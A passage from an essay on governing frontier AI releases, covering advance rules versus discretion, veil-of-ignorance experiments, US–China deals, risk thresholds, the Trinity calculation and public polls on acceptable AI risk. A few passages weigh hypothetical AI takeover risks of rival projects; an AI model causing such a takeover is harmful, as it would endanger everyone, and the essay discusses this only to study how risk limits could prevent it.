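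The result depends heavily on the numbers. If a bad release counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, discretion would do worse than the rule once she missed more than 1% of the bad cases. If the loss stayed at 10 but the rule blocked six of the eight good releases, she could miss up to 30% and still do better. Nobody knows the real figures, and people with different views on AI disagree about most of them.

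The example also assumes that the rule catches every bad release, but people write rules for dangers they have thought of, so a rule can miss some. If it does, discretion does worse than the rule only when its miss rate is more than 10 percentage points higher. A company can also use both, letting its judges be stricter than the rule but never looser. Say the rule misses 20% of bad releases and the judge misses 25%. The rule alone then yields 2 and discretion alone yields 3. If their mistakes are independent, a bad release gets past both only 5% of the time, and the combination yields 5, even though it still loses the two good releases.

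Adding up totals makes no sense if one of the bad releases could end human life, because no later successes could make up for it. The ten releases are also the same whatever policy the company adopts, so the totals leave out everything Kydland and Prescott were concerned with. In practice, a company that knew it faced a strict rule might build safer models or move to a country without one. Somebody also has to decide that a release counts as −10. If the people who write the rule stand to gain from releases, their bias will affect the rule just as it would have affected their later judgment.

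### Choosing without knowing your place

People are less able to tilt a rule in their own favor if they write it before they know who will gain from it. The philosopher John Rawls applied this idea to justice by asking what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy in it. He thought the result would be fair because nobody could choose principles to favor themselves. Rawls expected people to give priority to whoever ends up worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximize the overall benefit, even if some people did badly.

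In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, tested this with 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant harvested trees for a cash bonus in a group of four, though the other three "players" were in fact computer programs. Some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would try to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields, or help the players who started out worst off. Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before they learned which field was theirs, and the others chose afterwards.

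In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. That estimate is very uncertain because the study had only 239 participants, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. In two larger studies, each with about 890 people, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. Participants in one of these steered a figure around a field in real time instead of reading about the harvest. In the fourth study, the researchers told participants that they were playing with programs, and the odds were still 4.5 times as high behind the veil. The veil had no clear effect in the fifth study, where the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only the charts.

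After the harvest, the researchers gave people a new field and asked them to choose again, with everyone now knowing their position. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now had a selfish reason to switch. Of these, 66% kept their principle if they had first chosen behind the veil, against 30% of those who had known their field from the start. Among people who had first chosen to maximize the harvest and now had a reason to switch, only 29% in one group and 33% in the other kept their choice. The 66% is encouraging for anyone who hopes a norm will hold when it becomes inconvenient, but the other 34% gave up their principle for a bonus of at most £1.50.

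Weidinger and colleagues think fairness explains the effect better than fear of landing in a bad field. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because people gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst off will naturally call it fair.

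The experiment was about sharing gains, so it doesn't show how much danger people would accept. The veil may not help much with extinction, since everyone would be in the same position. It is more useful for deciding how to share the benefits of AI, because an executive behind it would have to consider that she might turn out to be the farmer who gains little. The fifth study also gives anyone drafting questions for the public reason for caution, because the effect seems to have depended on describing the principles in words.

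### Deals before anyone knows who will lead

*the singularity is a veil of ignorance*, a forum post, argues that the more radically we expect AI to change the world, the closer our ordinary uncertainty comes to Rawls's veil. Nobody can really forget who they are, as the veil requires, but someone rich today can't be sure of being rich after such a change. If the post is right, there may be agreements that people would accept now but refuse later.

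*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research group Forethought, applies this reasoning to the United States and China. It compares agreements made under uncertainty to insurance, which you can buy only before lightning strikes your house. Suppose each country has 10 units of resources and an even chance of using advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

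The average result is almost exactly the same with the deal as with the gamble. But suppose each country cares about orders of magnitude, so that going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that scale, 10,000 units count as 4 and 1 unit counts as 0, so the gamble is worth 2, the same as having 100 units for certain. The deal is worth 5,000 units to each country, 50 times as many.

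This advantage disappears as the odds shift. If one country came to think it had a 95% chance of winning, it would value the gamble at about 6,300 units and refuse an even split. Forethought calculates that both sides would accept an even split only while each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. The deal also depends on both countries being cautious. A leader who valued the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first would have no reason to sign, even if each side had a 50% chance.

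The same reasoning could apply to companies. A rule that whoever is ahead must slow down, or submit to stricter review, is easier to accept for a company that doesn't know whether it will be the one ahead. The leading American companies are close enough to each other that some of this uncertainty remains, but a company that already thinks it is winning will find the rule harder to accept.

Keeping such a deal is harder than making it. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that stronger parties have often broken their promises once they could do so safely. Forethought takes this seriously, because a country on the verge of a decisive advantage needn't fear sanctions or a bad reputation. It suggests that both sides could grow in step, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations, so that neither gets far enough ahead to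 gain from a large one. They could also build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their makers. The first approach fails if a country can build the decisive technology in secret, and nobody has tested the second. Forethought is fairly unsure that a deal of this size would be possible, though more hopeful than not.

A less ambitious reason to write rules early is that leaders may have to decide quickly and will use whatever is at hand. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. By June 1494, Spain and Portugal had signed a treaty that drew a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. They had no proper maps, and Columbus himself believed he had reached Asia. Brazilians speak Portuguese today largely because of where that line fell. Both parties may well have thought the deal fair, but the people who lived on the land had no say in it. A deal between two AI powers,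 or two AI companies, could leave out most of the world in the same way.

Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw thousands of wounded soldiers lying untended after the Battle of Solferino in 1859 and wrote a book with concrete proposals. A committee of five people in Geneva took these up and organized a conference, where a dozen states signed the first Geneva Convention, a treaty on the care of the wounded, in 1864. Dunant had no authority over any army, but he had a proposal ready for governments to adopt. The AI Futures Project's published conditions for pausing and resuming AI development could be useful in the same way. Officials may well ignore a draft like this, but it takes little effort to write, and people can criticize it while there is still time to improve it.

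### What if the old rule is wrong?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend and tells him not to return them that night. Then the drinker's child falls ill, and nobody else at the party is both sober and licensed to drive. Following the instruction may now be worse than breaking it. People could write a clause for each case if they could list everything that might happen, but nobody can do that for AI. A norm about releases, for instance, would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident. Living wills, in which patients say in advance which treatments they would accept, offer some evidence of how well people foresee what they will want.

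An exception for emergencies would help the drinker, and Kydland and Prescott allow for one in their proposal. But somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency, and a company in a race can treat any rival's announcement as one. Giving that decision to someone outside the company would make the exception harder to abuse, but using it would take longer.

Another objection to advance rules is that they let the past govern the present. Tremmel, in *Constitutions as non tyrannical contracts*, traces this debate to a letter of September 1789 in which Thomas Jefferson asked James Madison "whether one generation of men has a right to bind another". Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people who never agreed to it. He answers that an inherited constitution can protect democracy as well as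 limit it, because it secures the procedures by which living people debate and decide. This argument is stronger for rules about procedure and authority than for fixed limits.

Jefferson's complaint has less force with AI, because most of the people who wrote a norm will still be alive when it applies. But their knowledge may go out of date in a year or two. A disaster would also bind later generations more completely than any rule. If a ban on some kind of training turned out to be foolish, they could repeal it, as long as the ban allowed for repeal.

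The remaining danger is that people will settle something important before they understand it. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately to a few insiders for trivial sums. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can sign away, perhaps to a tenth of their future claims, and canceling deals that were clearly unwise even on the information available at the time.

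A review date is the simpler remedy. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries that signed it didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them, and they might never have signed without that provision. But a review gives up some of the advantage of deciding behind a veil of ignorance, because by then the parties know who is stronger, and the stronger one can demand better terms. If they expect this, they may race to be ahead on the day of the review, and Forethought warns that the original deal could then unravel. For AI companies, a norm that expired every two years could encourage the hurry it was meant to prevent.

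Amendment clauses have a similar drawback. Elster remarks that framers who try to keep a constitution from becoming a suicide pact may make it useless for preventing suicide. People who can easily change a rule that binds them will be most inclined to do so when it is about to stop them. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in the weeks before it released Astra, and Anthropic has changed its commitment to pause.

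Kydland and Prescott suggest that when Congress changes the rules of economic policy, the changes should take effect only after two years. Legislators could still correct a bad rule, but they couldn't suspend it to deal with an immediate problem. In AI, two years covers several generations of models, so a shorter delay of perhaps six months might be enough, as long as it outlasted the pressure to release any one model. The delay could apply only to changes that loosen a rule, so that a company could tighten its rules the same day it discovered a new danger. However, a rule that turned out to be too strict would keep blocking good releases for another six months, while competitors outside the arrangement could go ahead with theirs.

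## How much risk should the principles allow?

How much risk a rule allows largely determines whether it blocks good releases or lets bad ones through. A rule can cap the risk itself, cap an AI system's abilities as a stand-in for the risk, or require the benefits to exceed the risks by some margin. All three approaches rely at some point on estimates of probability, and nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of the worst outcomes.

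### Limits in other industries

Regulators of aircraft and power stations have used numerical limits on risk for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews many of these limits for lessons about AI. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Campos and colleagues convert this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

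The British nuclear regulator uses two limits. If a plant exposes a member of the public to more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, the risk is unacceptable. Below 1 in a million, it is "broadly acceptable". In between, the operator must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth. This requirement comes from a 1974 British law, and critics have said it is vague and slows innovation. Applied to AI, it would prevent a company from stopping safety work as soon as its risk fell below the upper limit.

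Many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill a lot of people at once. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, Britain's Health and Safety Commission considered a 1,000-death accident in the transport of dangerous substances unacceptable if its likelihood was above 1 in 10,000 per year, and acceptable if it was below 1 in a million. The Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations are 100,000 times stricter, at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. Someone borrowing a limit for AI would therefore have a lot of freedom to choose which one.

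Nobody wrote these limits with human extinction in mind, but we can extend them to it. A 1-in-10,000 chance per year of 1,000 deaths is an expected loss of 0.1 lives per year. To keep the expected loss the same when 8 billion lives are at stake, the chance would have to be 1 in 80 billion per year. Saunders, who is more cautious than most people in the industry, guesses that a 1-in-1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high for the Trinity test. A risk of that size today would mean 8 million expected deaths. AI may bring benefits that chemical tankers don't, but they would have to be enormous to justify the difference in risk.

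Koessler and colleagues found that regulators set risk limits in three ways. Some look at the risks people already accept, for example by driving, though as we have seen, accepting a personal risk doesn't imply accepting a shared one. Most seem to have copied other regulators, which may be why a limit of 1 in a million per year for individuals is so common. A few have weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators worked out from aviation how much benefit should outweigh one death, measuring benefit by company revenue. That would work badly for AI, because much of the good it might do, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never appear in any company's revenue.

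### Abilities as a stand-in

A company can test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The likelihood of an attack is much harder to estimate, because it also depends on how many people want to carry one out, how competent they are and how well society is prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that risk thresholds are right in principle but too unreliable to use alone. They recommend setting a risk threshold first, using it to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

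A risk model links the two by mapping the steps from an ability to a harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people will tolerate at most an extra 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. Suppose also that experts expect ten serious attempts per year, and that a model would raise each attempt's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. Without safeguards, the added risk is about 1 in 100 per year, so the safeguards have to defeat 99% of attempts to use the model this way. If a later model raises the chance of success by 1 in 100, they have to defeat 99.9%.

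Campos and colleagues describe this as a three-way relationship between the tolerated risk, the ability and the strength of the safeguards, in which any two determine the third. They add that few safeguards exist against the gravest dangers, so in practice a developer may only be able to stay within the limit by restricting the ability. Setting limits this way suits the absent stakeholders, because they can say how much risk they would tolerate and leave experts to work out what that means for ability and safeguards.

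Setting the number in advance also keeps a company from choosing a limit just after it has trained an expensive model, when it has every reason to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. But a fixed limit gives the company more reason to produce a low risk estimate, and Koessler and colleagues admit that the uncertainty in these estimates leaves plenty of room for this. They suggest bringing in outside assessors, or having different people estimate different steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it.

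Current practice falls well short of this scheme. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers mostly use capability thresholds that reflect whether a harm is possible, and often neglect outside factors that affect how likely it is. Ignoring likelihood can make a limit too strict or too loose. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to allow for faulty tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people get around, but companies often leave it out.

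Another problem is that many developers ask only how much risk a model adds compared with a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model may be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth in the series will be about 2.6 times as risky as the model they started from, though no single step looked large. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies might also count their rivals' expected models in the baseline. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of these models existed, would prevent both problems, though that risk would get harder to estimate every year.

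Some official guidance sets no numerical limit on risk. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tells developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. As an example, it quotes the US standards institute NIST, which recommends that where "catastrophic risks are present", development should cease until developers can manage the risks sufficiently. If any chance of catastrophe counts as a risk, this would have stopped frontier AI development some time ago, but developers who decide for themselves what "sufficiently" means would never have to stop.

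### The same risk twenty times

Saunders expects companies to make high-risk decisions repeatedly, so a limit on each decision may allow much more risk than it seems to. If a company takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster twenty times, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.0198

or about 2%. If five companies each do this, the chance is about 9.5%. To keep the total for one company at 1 in 1,000, each of its twenty decisions could carry a risk of only about 1 in 20,000.

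The risks may not be independent. If a single unknown fact about AI determined all twenty outcomes, the total risk would stay at 1 in 1,000, because a company that survived the first decision would survive the rest. The true total is probably between that and the total for independent risks. But each new model is more capable than the last, so surviving the earlier ones is fairly weak evidence about the next.

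The same problem arises when one decision carries several dangers. Regulators of American rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which was about the same total but simpler to use. Ziosi and colleagues found that, under their safety frameworks, AI companies mostly assess each danger separately and often have no rule for adding the risks up. A norm could cap the total risk from all dangers over a whole year. If the cap covered several companies, they would also have to agree on how to divide it.

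### The Trinity calculation

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat and cause more fusion, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

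Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, calculated that the bomb was incredibly unlikely to set the atmosphere on fire. He told Horgan in an interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, 2015) that Teller was quickly convinced and that he himself was completely certain by the time of the test. Enrico Fermi offered bets at Trinity on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension.

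Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. If the losses were always larger, the reaction would die out. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would fuse every time they collided with enough energy to overcome their repulsion.

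Even so, the losses were always at least 1.6 times the gains. A 2026 forum post, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, explains that the margin was this narrow only at billions of degrees. At lower temperatures, the losses were thousands of times greater than the gains. The bomb reached millions of degrees, and it was several orders of magnitude short of the energy needed to heat a large enough volume of air.

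However, the calculation relied on an assumption about how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had measured this before Trinity, so nobody could rule out ignition completely. Measurements in the 1950s, made with an accelerator built for the purpose, showed that fusion was less likely than Teller and his coauthors had assumed. In 1979 two other physicists concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

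Saunders originally wrote that the calculations had put the matter beyond reasonable doubt. The reader who corrected him cited the last-minute checking and the end of the 1946 report, which the Nuclear Secrecy Blog quotes. Teller and his coauthors thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they conceded a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way. Although five atomic bombs had already gone off, they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

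The best-known number in this story is also the least reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as reporting that he would not have proceeded if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was supposedly slightly lower. Horgan gives the same figure as one in *three million*, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of ignition. If Compton applied such a limit, it was a risk threshold for human extinction, and the public first learned of it 14 years after the test.

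Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives the scientists credit for checking but criticizes the conditions they worked under. Secrecy ruled out external review, and they had a strong motive to find the bomb safe to test. He compares the episode with Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. Its designers predicted a yield of 5 megatons and got about three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on their calculation than the Trinity scientists had and knew more about the physics. Ord would want the chance of a major error in the Trinity calculation to be below 1%, and given Castle Bravo, he isn't sure that it was.

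An error rate of 1% matters a great deal when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose the calculation gives a risk of 3 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the real risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.000003 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000013

or 13 in a million. More than three-quarters of this comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a more precise calculation would help less than a second team checking the first one's work. Ord suggests such a team, along with a "red team" whose job would be to make the best case against going ahead.

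### Overwhelming evidence of net benefit

Ideally, Saunders would like proof that the risk is acceptably low, regardless of how useful the system is. He doubts that anyone will understand AI well enough to provide it, so in his second principle he asks for overwhelming evidence of net benefit instead. A developer has to count the harms to the rest of society, examine the benefits as rigorously as the risks, and have independent people check the case for bias. The benefits must also exceed the risks by a wide margin. Saunders writes that a benefit-to-risk ratio of 1.1 isn't enough, but that a ratio of 10 might be if the developer is confident that it hasn't made a tenfold error.

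Saunders also ranks the evidence that a developer might offer, in substance as follows, from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the harm can't happen.
2. A solid theory that allows a precise estimate of the risk.
3. A safety case, meaning a structured argument that dangerous behavior can't happen, which scientists broadly accept and tests support.
4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous abilities and fail.
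5. A known danger whose cause the developers understand, with a fix that prevents all similar problems.
6. A known danger that the developers have only patched.
7. An argument for safety in which independent reviewers have found serious holes.
8. An argument for safety that no independent reviewer has seen.
9. "Vibes", or the impression of people who have used the system a little and noticed nothing wrong.

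Saunders considers the first impossible for AI, because nobody knows how to state the risks mathematically, and the second probably impossible too. Where a catastrophe is possible, he calls it unacceptably dangerous to just patch a problem, because developers who don't understand it can't know how many similar ones remain. He thinks safety cases are the best evidence AI companies could realistically produce. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of, and may give a false sense of safety when a technology changes quickly.

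Tests that find no failures are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million, we would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to resemble the situations the system will actually meet, and we can't run trials of a catastrophe.

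The list also mixes the type of evidence with who has checked it. The Trinity calculation would rank second because it used solid physical theory, but eighth because no outsider had reviewed it. A norm should probably set separate requirements for evidence and review.

A commenter on the essay objected that the tenfold margin would cripple many actors, including responsible ones. In the commenter's example, an American government project has an 8% chance of causing an AI takeover, and a Chinese project with almost no precautions has a 50% chance. If the American project would prevent the Chinese one from succeeding, it removes about six times as much risk as it creates. A tenfold margin would still forbid it unless it cut its own risk to 5%, and would leave the world facing the 50% risk. The commenter added that the policy might be good even if it was crippling.

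Saunders replied that on reflection he didn't endorse a tenfold margin measured in percentage points of extinction risk. He called the margin "sort of a crutch" and suggested that he might really want a 95% chance that the action is net positive, after allowing for the developer's bias. He remained suspicious of any case where the two sides exactly balance.

If the 95% in the replacement refers to outcomes, it would allow an action with a 96% chance of doing some good and a 4% chance of killing everyone. Saunders more likely means that people should be 95% confident in the overall assessment, but that wouldn't limit how bad things could be in the other 5% of cases. Another commenter proposed looking instead at how many people without a conflict of interest had studied the decision, how diverse they were and how much they agreed. An outsider could check this much more easily than a ratio.

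A tenfold margin also gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000,000 units of whatever we value, and a developer puts its probability at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is 1,000, so the developer needs benefits worth 10,000. If the true probability is 1 in 100, the expected loss is also 10,000, which cancels the benefits. Smaller errors can also combine to use up the margin. If the developer underestimates the risk by a factor of four and overestimates the benefits by a factor of three, the action would be expected to do more harm than good. The two versions of Compton's figure differ by a factor of nine, which is nearly the whole margin.

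### Limits without reliable probabilities

Koessler and colleagues defend explicit risk limits, even though a figure like 1 in a million may look falsely precise if nobody can measure the probability. They argue that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, so the choice is between an explicit limit and an implicit one. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Crossing one could, for example, oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

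A limit can also determine who bears the burden of proof. With a limit of 1 in a million, a developer that can't show its risk is below 1 in 100 has no case for going ahead, even if nobody can show that the risk is high. The physicist Percy Bridgman took roughly this view in 1946, when the United States was planning to explode an atomic bomb underwater. He admitted knowing little nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. Taken literally, his standard would forbid nearly everything, but a norm could require a grade of evidence instead of a number. For instance, it might bar companies from releasing a system that could plausibly cause extinction unless independent scientists have accepted a safety case for it.

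Expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, would still be difficult to use even with better estimates. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. That would rule out building AI, but also refusing to build it, since refusing might carry a small chance of extinction too. If the loss is finite, someone has to decide how large it is, and philosophers disagree about whether to count possible future people. Counting 8 trillion of them instead of the 8 billion people now alive makes the loss 1,000 times larger, far more than a tenfold margin can cover.

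Even with agreed values, maximizing expected value can lead to a course that almost certainly ends in disaster. For example, each gamble in a series might make the world 1% better but carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending it. The expected gain is about ten times the expected loss, so each gamble just about meets Saunders's original margin. After 1,000 gambles, there is a 63% chance that everyone is dead. The expected value is still about 7,700 times its starting value, because in the other 37% of cases the world is about 21,000 times better. Someone who maximizes expected value should keep going, even though the chance that anyone is left after 5,000 gambles is below 1%. The principles therefore need to cap the total risk as well as set a margin for each decision.

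A cap doesn't help when every option exceeds it, as in the example of the American and Chinese projects. The norm would then need another clause, perhaps requiring the least dangerous option and a serious attempt to get the rival to stop. It would also need a rule about who estimates the risks. The reader who invented the example assumed that the estimates came from third parties with access to both projects and no stake in either. Without that condition, any developer could excuse an 8% risk by claiming that its rival's was 50%.

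## How can anyone find out what the absent people want?

A norm that caps the risk from AI needs a numerical limit, and the people who would bear the risk have a good claim to help choose it. The obvious first step is to survey a random sample of them. American pollsters ran many surveys about AI in the second half of 2026, but they mostly asked how worried people were. An executive deciding whether to train a model would learn more from surveys that asked how much risk people would accept, and for what benefits.

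### How much risk people say they would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports an Australian survey of 933 people, one of the few to ask this directly. About half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Ninety-four percent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying.

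These questions are better than most because they include what people would have to give up for safety, but the answers don't establish a limit on acceptable risk. A 1% risk is 10,000 times the 1-in-a-million limit that many regulators use for individuals. Someone who refuses a 1% risk might accept 1 in 1,000, or no risk at all. Support for the delay shows that people prefer a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk, but not that they would accept 0.5%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 0.5% risk would still mean 40 million expected deaths.

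The aviation answer is hard to convert into a limit for AI, though it sounds stricter. Noetel, a psychologist, puts the risk from AI at at least 4,000 times the risk of flying, as if five Dreamliners crashed every day. That comparison treats one possible disaster as a steady series of smaller ones, and people can reasonably care about the difference, as the example of the village with two doctors showed. Some of the 94% may also have meant only that AI should be very safe.

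Economists sometimes calculate an acceptable risk from assumptions about how much people value wealth, instead of asking them. The results vary so much that a company could find a model to support nearly any policy. In a 2023 paper, the economist Charles Jones found that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that life at today's income is worth 6 to someone and death is worth 0. If every doubling of her income is worth the same to her, becoming 20 times richer might raise the 6 to 9. She should then accept up to a 1-in-3 chance of death in exchange for that wealth, because two-thirds of 9 is 6. If no fortune could raise the 6 above 6.1, she should accept at most about a 1.6% chance. Jones's own model can also justify a 1-in-3 chance of extinction under the first kind of assumption, and becomes quite conservative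 under the second. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a planner who would give up a substantial share of everyone's consumption to avoid an almost negligible risk of extinction.

These models also assume that people want what AI would bring. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a Blue Rose Research poll that asked about 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Only 20% found a world without work appealing, and 65% opposed it, though some in the industry count it among the main benefits. Longer lives and a stable climate are presumably more popular, so the half of Noetel's respondents who refused may have been turning down a better deal than the one on offer.

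### Stop, slow down or prove it safe

Other polls ask under what conditions anyone should build very capable AI. In a poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, 64% felt that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. It is unclear what would count as proof. Saunders considers a mathematical proof of safety impossible, so a company that required one would never build such a system. If it accepted weaker evidence, it would again have to judge its own safeguards.

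Poll results depend heavily on the options people are given. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Two months earlier, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. The Blue Rose question didn't include slowing down, so many of the people who would push the button might accept a slowdown if someone offered it.

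People may object to who is building the technology as well as to the technology itself. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Some might feel differently about a public project, given that 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. There is also no majority against AI as such. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits, and 35.6% agreed that not creating it would be irresponsible.

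Survey respondents can call every aim important without having to choose between them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% of Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half say the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. These figures rank the aims but don't show how much of one people would give up for another. Quinnipiac did include a mild drawback in one question, and 86% still wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

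Sponsors can overstate results like these. Only 5% in the Future of Life Institute's poll supported fast, unregulated development. In the institute's announcement, its president described this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the other 95% could include people who have no opinion, or who reject unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

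I trust these polls to show the direction people want, because pollsters with different interests keep finding support for going more slowly and with outside checks. The polls are much weaker evidence that people want any particular rule.

### What a question does to its answer

Even a carefully written survey can mismeasure beliefs about very small probabilities. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a questionnaire that asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two. People answered with a slider that started at 0 and moved in steps of 1%, so someone who believed the chance was one in a million had to choose between zero and a figure 10,000 times too high. If 1,000 people all believed this, and 50 of them moved the slider to 1% and the rest chose zero, the average answer would be 1 in 2,000, which is 500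 times what they believed.

A survey could list risks, each ten times smaller than the last and each compared to something familiar. One in 1,000 is about the chance of tossing ten heads in a row, and one in a million is about the chance of tossing twenty. People might still give much the same answer for both risks, and then the exact number in a norm shouldn't be based on the survey.

Asking about extinction may also put the idea into people's heads. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized a survey of AI researchers for this, after half of them had put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. The Existential Risk Observatory avoids the problem by asking people to list three things that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. It found that 34% named AI, whereas 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents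 were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The gap isn't all due to prompting, because a person can worry about AI and still put three other dangers above it. The results also hardly changed when the polling firm YouGov reworded a 2023 question so that it no longer assumed AI could end humanity.

Recent events can also affect poll results. In early September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes this as part of a debate that was reaching the wider public. Quinnipiac and CBS News published their polls later that month. Some opinions have also shifted over a longer period. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity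 rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A norm based on either year's poll would have looked partisan or out of date in the other year.

It is also hard to tell from polls how much people care. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The title's "don't care" seems unfair, because people may doubt that their vote could reduce the risk. Still, when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, those about existential risk moved them least, and those about jobs and children moved them most. If the public wrote principles for AI companies, it might not put extinction first.

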